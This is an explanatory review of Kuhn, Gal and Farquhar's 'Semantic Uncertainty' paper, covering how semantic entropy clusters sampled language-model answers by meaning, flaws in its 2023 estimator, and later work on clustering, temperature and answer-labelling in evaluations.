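# "Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, ICLR 2023): measuring a language model's uncertainty over meanings

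## What problem does the paper address, and why does token-level entropy mislead?

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, introduced semantic entropy, a score for how much a large language model's possible answers to one question differ in meaning. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce fluent text whether or not it is true, so users need another signal of when to trust an answer. Semantic entropy was meant to provide that signal for free-form answers, which the model composes itself instead of choosing from a list. It was also meant to work on existing models, without extra training or labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

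The paper comes from OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, which Gal heads, according to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page. OATML's *Lorenz Kuhn* page lists Kuhn as a doctoral student there from 2021 to 2024. Farquhar joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022 and continued to supervise students with Gal, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* page. Kuhn and colleagues first presented the work as a poster at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. The full text of *Semantic Uncertainty* went online on 19 February 2023, and they presented it that year at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences, which labelled it a "top 25% paper".

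### From token probabilities to entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the next token is a random draw from that distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of that exact answer, its sequence probability. Suppose the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.8 and then, after "Thomas", gives "Jefferson" 0.9. The answer "Thomas Jefferson" has a sequence probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For an answer *s* with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and a question *x*, the general rule is

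$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. An outcome with probability *p* carries a "surprise" of −ln *p*, which is zero for a certainty and grows as *p* shrinks, and entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum p \ln p$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin. Predictive entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over exact answers. There are too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate this entropy by asking the model the same question *M* times and averaging the negative log-probabilities of its answers.

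$$PE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p(s^{(m)} \mid x)$$

A useful uncertainty score should be higher on questions the model gets wrong. The standard test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect AUROC is 1. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Kuhn and colleagues reverse the comparison in their written definition, giving the correct answer the higher uncertainty. A good uncertainty score would then have an AUROC below 0.5, and their results only make sense under the usual definition.

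AUROC measures only ranking. Other metrics measure calibration, which is whether answers with a stated probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues avoided calibration metrics because these require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which is infeasible to compute for free text.

### One meaning, many sentences

The main problem with predictive entropy, according to the paper, is that it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Much of the earlier work on uncertainty in neural networks dealt with image classification, where the classes are mutually exclusive, so probability spread over several classes reflects real doubt about the image. But two different sentences can mean the same thing. A model that puts half its probability on "France's capital is Paris" and half on "Paris is France's capital" has no doubt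 about the capital, yet its predictive entropy is above zero because the two strings of tokens differ.

Kuhn and colleagues work through a small example, with three possible answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Possible answers | Entropy over exact answers | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

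In the first row every answer means something different, so both entropies are −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.94. The second row only swaps "Rome" for "It's Paris". The three probabilities stay the same, and so does the entropy over exact answers, although the model now puts nine tenths of its probability on Paris. To get the entropy over meanings, one first adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and then computes −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.33. (Deciding which answers share a meaning is a job for a second, smaller model.)

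By the chain rule for entropy, the gap between the two figures is the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. In the second row, 0.943 = 0.325 + 0.618, so about two thirds of the apparent uncertainty is a choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The wording term depends on how many natural phrasings an answer has, and it can be much larger than the entropy over meanings. A model with ten equally likely ways of saying "Paris" has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, while a model split evenly between the single words "Paris" and "Rome" has an entropy of only 0.69. Anyone ranking questions by predictive entropy would therefore trust the first model less than the second. The harm in practice depends on how much the wording varies, and the two entropies are almost equal for a model that nearly always replies with one stock word.

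Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already run into the problem in experiments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they started from the hypothesis that a model's answers are more diverse when it makes them up than when it knows them. They sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy, which helped separate right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its AUROC fell as the models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, and the team concluded that answer entropy is "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows the answer, especially as models grow. This is probably the best independent evidence for the argument in *Semantic Uncertainty*, since the researchers had no semantic method to promote,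 and it suggests that the problem gets worse with scale.

OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post for the group's 2024 follow-up paper in *Nature*, explains that ordinary entropy cannot distinguish between a model that might phrase the same answer in many ways and one that might give many answers with different meanings.

### Too many sentences, of unequal length

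Kuhn and colleagues name two more difficulties, which would remain even if no two sentences shared a meaning. The first is the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so any estimate rests on a tiny fraction of them. Rare answers make the estimate less reliable because each carries a large surprise, and real questions have far more of them than the first row of the table. In that row, "London" has a tenth of the probability but supplies about a quarter of the entropy, and ten draws will miss it about a third of the time. A sample of six "Paris" and four "Rome" gives an estimate of 0.78, while one with five "Paris", three "Rome" and two "London" gives 1.08.

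The other difficulty is length. Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to look improbable however confident the model is at each step. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the token log-probabilities instead of summing them:

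$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

Both answers now get the same value, ln 0.9. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this a heuristic and credits its popularity to Malinin and Gales (2020), who used it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* to compare outputs of different lengths.

Kuhn and colleagues are wary of length normalisation, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. They write that it has little theoretical justification so far and that it assumes an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. That is sometimes roughly true, but not when longer answers really are more uncertain. In TriviaQA, for example, the reference answer is typically a word or two, so a long reply is less likely to match it.

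Later measurements support this caution. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Uncertainty based on raw sequence probability rose with length, as expected, but two scores that average over tokens fell, so averaging had overcorrected. Whether uncertainty should vary with length depended on the task. Translation quality barely changed with length, accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped as solutions got longer, and summary quality rose slightly. On mathematical reasoning, *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalisation lowered the AUROC of two scores on all three datasets tested, and that length alone, with shorter solutions counted as more confident, was a competitive signal.

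*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) also points out that a normalised figure is no longer the probability that the model produces the answer, so results that depend on that interpretation no longer hold. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become very small. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, though the mathematics results are a reason to check it on each new task.

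### Earlier approaches

Kuhn and colleagues were responding to two lines of work. In the first, which is probabilistic, Malinin and Gales studied entropy over whole sequences in machine translation and speech recognition. They used ensembles of models trained from different random starting points, with ten models for each translation task and six for speech. Their scores treat each exact sequence separately and ignore shared meaning, but they did notice an effect of this. When they scored unfamiliar inputs, giving more weight to the less probable candidate outputs helped in translation and hurt in speech recognition. They suggested that this was because a sentence can have several equally good translations, while a recording has only one correct transcript.

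The second line of work has the model evaluate its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers, listed them in a new prompt as "brainstormed ideas", proposed one as the possible answer and asked the model whether it was true or false. The score, called p(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". Including the other samples improved the model's judgments of short answers, and adding worked examples to the prompt made the probabilities much better calibrated. Wording matters less here because the model only has to choose between two labels. The same team had noted that good calibration on multiple-choice questions depends on showing the options, since otherwise probability is split between paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

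Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Its training data had 30 sampled answers per question, each marked right or wrong. After training on trivia, the largest version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on filling in a passage's missing word. Adding the missing-word task and two others to the training data raised the missing-word score to 0.853, so the weakness came largely from gaps in the training data. That weakness is still serious in a tool meant to warn about unfamiliar questions. Kuhn and colleagues cite it, along with the need for labels and extra training, as a reason to prefer an unsupervised method. They lacked the hardware to run P(IK) themselves, so they based their case against it on the published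 results.

Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty under a single unmodified model, so it cannot distinguish missing knowledge from uncertainty that arises because a question is ambiguous or has many right answers. For example, if a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 spread its probability evenly over all 74 correct replies, its semantic entropy would be 4.30 even though it would never make a mistake. Malinin and Gales could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using an ensemble. They subtracted the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference measures how much the models disagree, which is a sign of missing knowledge, while the average entropy reflects uncertainty built into the task. Kuhn and colleagues used one model because they judged that training several large ones would often be too expensive.

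## How does semantic entropy turn sampled answers into an uncertainty score?

Computing semantic entropy takes three steps. The language model answers the same question several times, a smaller model sorts the answers into clusters by meaning, and a formula gives the entropy of the clusters. Sampling is routine, but clustering is harder to get right, and the 2023 entropy formula had a flaw that the Oxford group later removed.

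### Sampling the answers

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in most of their experiments. All ten come from the same unmodified model and prompt, so they differ only because sampling is random (a temperature setting controls how random). Sampling follows the model's own probabilities because the score should describe them. The team also tried a form of beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel and favours the most probable ones. Its answers overlapped more in wording, and the AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

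Ordinary sampling produces a different meaning only by chance, and many samples repeat earlier answers. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that searches for other meanings deliberately. The method takes a first answer, finds a word whose replacement would change the meaning, substitutes a likely alternative and lets the model finish the sentence. It then reweights the results, because this procedure produces unusual meanings too often.

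On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, ten such answers contained 74% more clusters than ten ordinary samples. This barely changed the AUROC on CoQA and raised it by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA, but raised it by 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and has whole sentences as answers. Ordinary sampling therefore seems good enough for short factual answers, but less so for longer ones.

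### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if, given the question, each implies the other. This is bidirectional entailment. They test it with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that reads two texts and labels the pair "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. Theirs was DeBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The clustering then runs as follows:

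1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The algorithm compares the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster. It puts the question in front of both answers and runs the classifier on the pair in both orders.
3. If both labels are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster. If not, the algorithm tries the next cluster.
4. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one, and the algorithm returns to step 2 until no answers are left.

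The question has to be included because short answers often aren't statements. "Paris" alone asserts nothing, so it does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". When it follows the question "What is the capital of France?", it does entail that sentence.

If ten answers have ten different meanings, the algorithm compares all 45 pairs, which takes 90 classifier calls. If all ten have the same meaning, each new answer is compared with only one representative, so 9 pairs and 18 calls are enough. Each call takes little computation because the classifier is much smaller than the language model. OATML estimates in a blog post that semantic entropy with about five samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

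### How often the clusters are wrong

To check the classifier, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each dataset. The classifier agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA (the main text has 95.5%, the appendix 95.3%). The paper doesn't give the share of equivalent pairs, which makes these figures less informative, because a classifier that labelled every pair "same" would score well if most pairs matched. Accuracy was only 61% in a further check of 100 classifications of answers sampled at a high temperature, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage.

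If matching errors were independent, ten equivalent answers would all land in one cluster only about half the time (0.927⁹ ≈ 0.51). The real figure is probably much higher, because many samples are exact repeats and easy to match. Still, wrongly separating one of ten equivalent, equally weighted answers raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33, as much as the "London" answer contributes in the Paris example.

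Errors also make the clusters depend on the order of the answers. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so the algorithm can compare a new answer with just one member of each cluster. A classifier that sometimes accepts near-matches breaks this rule. For example, it might match "1998" with "October 1998", and "October 1998" with "1 October 1998", but not "1998" with "1 October 1998". If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes first, the full date ends up alone, and with equal weights the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that they did not notice it when they inspected the clusters.

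Dates caused a failure in OATML's *Nature* paper. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The entailment test had technically worked, since the full date implies the year but not vice versa. Requiring entailment in both directions was too strict for this question.

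OATML's blog post gives an example of the system wrongly merging different answers. For a question asking what encephalitis is an inflammation of, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only one is right. Such merges hide real uncertainty, whereas wrong splits like the one over dates cause false alarms. OATML recommends checking examples before using the method in a product.

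For biographies, OATML loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998". It also makes the order of the answers matter more, because "1998" would match "2 March 1998" too, which contradicts "1 October 1998".

### Replacing the entailment classifier

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi argue that the weak point of the clustering step is the comparison between answers, while researchers have focused on better formulas for combining those comparisons. For each of 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. The classifier's entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29, although the two answers in every pair gave the same correct fact.

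One of their examples pairs "Charles Darwin" with a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The date does not follow from the name, so a good entailment classifier should reject this pair. As with BSkyB, the problem comes mostly from using mutual entailment to decide whether two answers agree. Choosing the shortest and longest answers also exaggerates the mismatch compared with a typical pair.

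To fix this, they trained a model specifically for this comparison. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model mark each as right or wrong against a reference answer. They then trained an encoder, which turns a question and answer into a vector (a list of numbers), to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. Two answers share a cluster if the similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.5. On the pairs of short and long answers, the average similarity rose to 0.80.

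Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images. The mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The strongest existing method in the comparison, which uses graded similarities instead of hard clusters, scored 0.68, and the best method with the new encoder scored 0.76. Comparing the answers to one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.2, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input lowered the best score from 0.759 to 0.742, which supports the original decision to include it.

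However, this makes the method less independent of labels. Its training used right-or-wrong judgments on 1,720 questions, although these came from a different dataset and a different language model from those in the tests.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, November 2026) also drops the entailment classifier, but without training a new model. It uses an existing sentence encoder, again with the question included, and looks for compact, well-separated groups among the vectors. This method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but most gains over ordinary semantic entropy were small. For Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, the differences ranged from −0.010 to +0.017, while the reported standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also used labelled answers, which the entailment version does not need,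 to tune two clustering thresholds for each model and dataset.

Their description of the algorithm suggests another weakness. The algorithm puts all the answers in one cluster only if their vectors are nearly identical, and otherwise splits them into at least two. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as two meanings, which is the problem semantic entropy was supposed to solve.

The two papers seem to disagree about how badly entailment performs. On TriviaQA, Hoche and colleagues reported an average of 0.577 for ordinary semantic entropy, while Raveendran and colleagues reported 0.791 with Falcon and 0.784 with Llama 2. The models differed, but answer length probably accounts for much of the difference. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", whereas Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length. Entailment appears to work well for short answers and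 poorly when some replies include extra details.

Existing encoders can rate contradictory sentences as similar. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct sentence, a general-purpose encoder still gave the two versions a similarity of 0.91. A model trained for the specific comparison therefore looks like the better replacement for the entailment classifier when answers are long, though there is little reason to replace the classifier when they are short.

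### From clusters to a number

As in the Paris example, the last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster *c* and takes the entropy of these sums:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

*Semantic Uncertainty* estimates this entropy from the clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ that the sample happens to contain:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

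This estimator is biased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would differ from the true entropy, although Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased. It gives every cluster the same weight, however probable the cluster is, so one rare answer can dominate the score. The table compares the estimate with the true entropy for four sets of cluster probabilities, assuming that the sample contains every cluster. The top two rows show the Paris example, first without and then with a shared meaning.

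| Cluster probabilities | True semantic entropy | 2023 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

In the Paris example the estimator nearly erases the difference that the example was meant to show. The bottom two rows are worse, because a model that is 99% sure of one answer gets a much higher uncertainty score than a model that is split evenly between two. (An answer with a probability of 1% turns up in about one in ten samples of ten.)

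Aichberger and colleagues identified the error in 2024. An equal-weight average is valid only if the items are drawn from the distribution in question, so that likely clusters appear more often, but a list of distinct clusters includes each one only once. Aichberger and colleagues also write that one cannot sample clusters directly, which slightly overstates the case, because drawing an answer and noting its cluster does sample a cluster. The mistake is to discard the repeats. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, averaging over the ten answers gives (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10, or 0.33, which is correct. Even then, a difficulty remains because the true probability of a cluster includes wordings that never appeared in the sample.

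Their estimator weights each cluster's log-probability by that cluster's share of the total probability. They compared it with the 2023 version on Meta's open OPT models, which Kuhn and colleagues had used, with ten sampled answers per question. The AUROC rose by 0.015 to 0.027 on CoQA and 0.014 to 0.023 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.41–0.51, which is chance or worse, to 0.78–0.90.

Not all of this gain comes from the weighting. Aichberger and colleagues also left the probabilities inside the logarithm unnormalised because doing so worked better. This adds −ln *Z* to the entropy, where *Z* is the summed probability of the sampled answers, so their score also rises when every answer is improbable.

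OATML's *Nature* paper, published the same month, made a similar correction. It first divides the cluster probabilities by their total so that they sum to one, and then computes an ordinary entropy:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(C_j \mid x)}$$

The division matters because the paper uses length-normalised probabilities, which need not sum to one. For example, a cluster of two answers whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 would get a "probability" of 1.8. With the exact probabilities from the table and every cluster present, the new formula returns the true entropy in all four rows. A discrete variant replaces the length-normalised probabilities with each cluster's share of the sampled answers.

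OATML's blog post says the change gave "much better results", although the two estimators should have the same expected value. In the Paris example, their expected values differ. With unlimited samples, every cluster appears, and for the row with 0.9 and 0.1 the old formula gives 1.20 and the new one 0.33. With ten samples, "London" is missing about 35% of the time, and the expected values are about 0.82 and 0.21 if the cluster probabilities are known. The new formula is therefore biased too, because it leaves out meanings that were not sampled, but it is much closer to the true entropy. The formulas would still disagree if the sums in the post ran over sampled answers instead of clusters, since with unlimited samples they would give 0.33 and 0.13.

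The older form is still used in software. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of a library of uncertainty methods, has a default option called "mean", credited to the 2023 paper, and an alternative called "direct", credited to Aichberger and colleagues. Neither option quite matches the formula cited for it. The "mean" option averages over sampled answers instead of clusters, which improves on the published version. But by default it adds an answer's probability again each time the answer recurs, so a sample of five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London" scores −1.04, although an entropy cannot be negative. The "direct" option also runs over sampled answers, so a cluster with nine members contributes its term nine times instead of once. Comparing published results for "semantic entropy" therefore requires checking which of these formulas produced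 them.

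## What did the experiments show?

Kuhn and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts which questions a model will get wrong. They used OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the 2023 scores below are weak evidence of how the method performs on current systems.

The team took about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. For CoQA, the prompt contained the conversation so far and the passage with the answer. For TriviaQA, it contained ten worked examples but no passage, so the model had to answer from memory. The 30B model got 82% of the CoQA questions right and 51% of those from TriviaQA.

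In the main comparison, the 30B model gave one answer for marking, chosen by beam search, and ten sampled answers for measuring uncertainty. The marked answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

### The main comparison

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, against 0.802 for length-normalised entropy. On CoQA the scores were 0.767 and 0.753. These margins are small. Given 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy would give the wrong answer the higher uncertainty in about 26 more pairs on TriviaQA and 14 more on CoQA.

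With this many questions, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.008 on CoQA, so the TriviaQA difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The CoQA difference is less certain, but both methods scored the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate standard errors imply.

*Semantic Uncertainty* reports much larger gains over p(True), but shows them only in graphs. It also tested p(True) under harder conditions than those in which the method was developed. Kadavath and colleagues had used a 52B model with twenty worked examples in the prompt, while Kuhn and colleagues could only use models up to 30B and ten examples.

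Another baseline, the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers, did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the 13B model on CoQA. Like predictive entropy, it treats paraphrases as different answers, and the top two may be "Thomas Edison" and "Edison".

### Do wrong answers vary more in meaning?

The method assumes that a model's answers differ more in meaning when it doesn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, the ten samples formed 3.89 clusters on average when the marked answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27.

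Counting the clusters gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, almost as good as length-normalised entropy, even though the count ignores the answers' probabilities. This is good evidence that variation in meaning is a strong signal of whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct.

The count did worse on CoQA, with an AUROC of 0.66. Correctly answered questions averaged 1.27 clusters, so at least 73% of them had only one, and a count cannot rank questions that have the same number. Semantic entropy could still rank them because the 2023 formula gives a single cluster the negative logarithm of its total probability rather than zero, and this value is lower when the model is more confident in its wording. Length-normalised entropy ignores meaning and still scored 0.75, so most of the signal on CoQA probably came from the answers' probabilities.

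### Number of samples and model size

Semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy grew with the number of samples, which Kuhn and colleagues attribute to better handling of repeated answers. They tried up to 20 samples on CoQA with the three smaller models and found no significant improvement beyond ten.

Semantic entropy's lead also grew with model size, and on CoQA it appeared only with the larger models. That trend did not clearly continue in later models. In OATML's *Nature* paper, semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from 7B to 70B.

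### Temperature

Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on both datasets, for semantic entropy and for length-normalised entropy. Kadavath and colleagues had used a temperature of 1 for their entropy baseline, so the baseline in the 2023 comparison was probably stronger than in earlier work.

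At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalised entropy beat semantic entropy. The likely cause is the drop in clustering accuracy described earlier, to 61% at a temperature of 1.5.

The *Nature* paper used a temperature of 1, and OATML reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to sampling details. But the paper also excluded unlikely tokens by letting the model choose, at each step, only from the 50 most likely tokens and only from those that made up the top 90% of the probability. This removes some of the nonsense that a higher temperature produces, and may explain why temperature seemed to matter less.

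Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared semantic entropy at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. With Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the lower temperature raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.833 on TriviaQA and by about 0.06 on two other question sets. Only the uncertainty estimate changed, because the answer graded for correctness was always the model's most likely continuation, which does not depend on temperature. These gains are at least twice as large as the margins between methods in the 2023 paper.

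Lamb and colleagues also learned a temperature for each dataset from about 60,000 questions with reference answers. This raised the AUROC further on two of the three datasets, to 0.844 on TriviaQA and from 0.653 to 0.717 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC fell slightly on the third, from 0.745 to 0.737. However, this tuning requires reference answers, which semantic entropy otherwise doesn't need.

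In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy improved on all three metrics as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.4, with one metric going from 0.548 to 0.773, and there was no peak near 0.5. The best temperature evidently depends on the model and the questions, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting point but worth checking on each new system.

### How reliable were the right-or-wrong labels?

An AUROC is only as good as the labels behind it, and Rouge-L has a built-in bias against long answers. Its usual form, F1, balances the share of the answer's words that match the reference against the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the score is

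$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.5 and passes the 0.3 threshold. "The capital of France is Paris" is also correct, but it fails because its extra words lower the score to 0.29. A wrong answer can also pass, as when "2 October 1998" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998".

Kuhn and colleagues checked the automatic Rouge-L labels by marking 200 of the 30B model's answers by hand for each dataset. The two sets of labels agreed 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. The disagreement on CoQA is more serious than it looks because few answers there were wrong. About 22 of the 200 Rouge-L labels were mistaken, and if the sample resembled the full set, Rouge-L marked only about 35 of the answers wrong. The paper does not report how many of the mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, but if most were, they would make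 up a large part of the "wrong" group.

The team also repeated the comparison with stricter rules:

| Dataset and rule for a correct answer | Answers marked correct | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Rouge-L above 0.3 | 51% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA, Rouge-L above 0.5 | 46% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 39% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA, Rouge-L above 0.3 | 82% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
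| CoQA, Rouge-L above 0.5 | 77% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| CoQA, exact match | 65% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

The TriviaQA result is stable across the matching rules. On CoQA the lead shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002 under exact matching, though that is a poor rule for a dataset whose answers can take many forms. All these rules penalise extra words, so agreement between them is weak evidence that answer length did not affect the result.

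### Later tests with better labels

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that errors in marking answers right or wrong only add noise if they are unrelated to an uncertainty score. At worst, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any method. Errors that correlate with the score can change which method appears best. For example, Rouge-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and scores based on raw sequence probability tend to rate long answers as uncertain. When Rouge-L marks a correct long answer wrong, the high uncertainty counts as a successfully detected error.

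Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. An answer's length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when answers were marked by word overlap, but it ranked last when a language model judged whether they were correct. On a set of 450 answers, language-model judges also agreed with human annotators more closely than the other marking methods did.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the comparison between semantic and length-normalised entropy on two newer open models, using both Rouge-L at the 0.3 threshold and GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives average AUROCs over three question sets.

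| Model and prompt | Semantic, Rouge-L | Length-normalised, Rouge-L | Semantic, judge | Length-normalised, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.751 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.633 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.659 |

Semantic entropy was ahead in all four rows with the judge's labels, so its advantage does not depend on Rouge-L. The lead varied widely, and for Llama with five examples in the prompt it was 0.014, the same as on CoQA in 2023. Such examples encourage a standard answer format, which probably leaves fewer paraphrases for the clustering to merge.

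Other methods depended much more on the labels. The result for perplexity, which here scores a single answer by its average token probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one dataset. This is a 31% drop, but the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. The paper also reports very poor agreement between Rouge-L and human annotators on 200 answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which Rouge-L and the judge disagreed, so this does not contradict the 89% and 96% from 2023.

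Judges also make mistakes, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* estimates that relying on a single judge can give an AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, more than either margin in the 2023 paper. Averaging over four judges roughly halves that standard deviation. With averaged judges, length-normalised semantic entropy finished in the top three in 56% of comparisons, the highest share of 14 methods, while ordinary predictive entropy never finished in the top three.

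Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, used human labels for 100 answers from each of 12 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, they rated Rouge-L as a medium-quality marker at the 0.3 threshold and a good one at 0.1. This fits the arithmetic above, since with a one-word reference Rouge-L accepts correct answers of up to five words at 0.3 and up to 18 at 0.1.

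In that test, semantic entropy came fourth of seven methods, with an AUROC of 0.76. The best method, asking the model to state its confidence, scored 0.92. Medium-quality automatic markers lowered the best method's score by 0.22 on average and semantic entropy's by only 0.03, enough to reverse their order. Poor labels can therefore make a better method look worse than semantic entropy.

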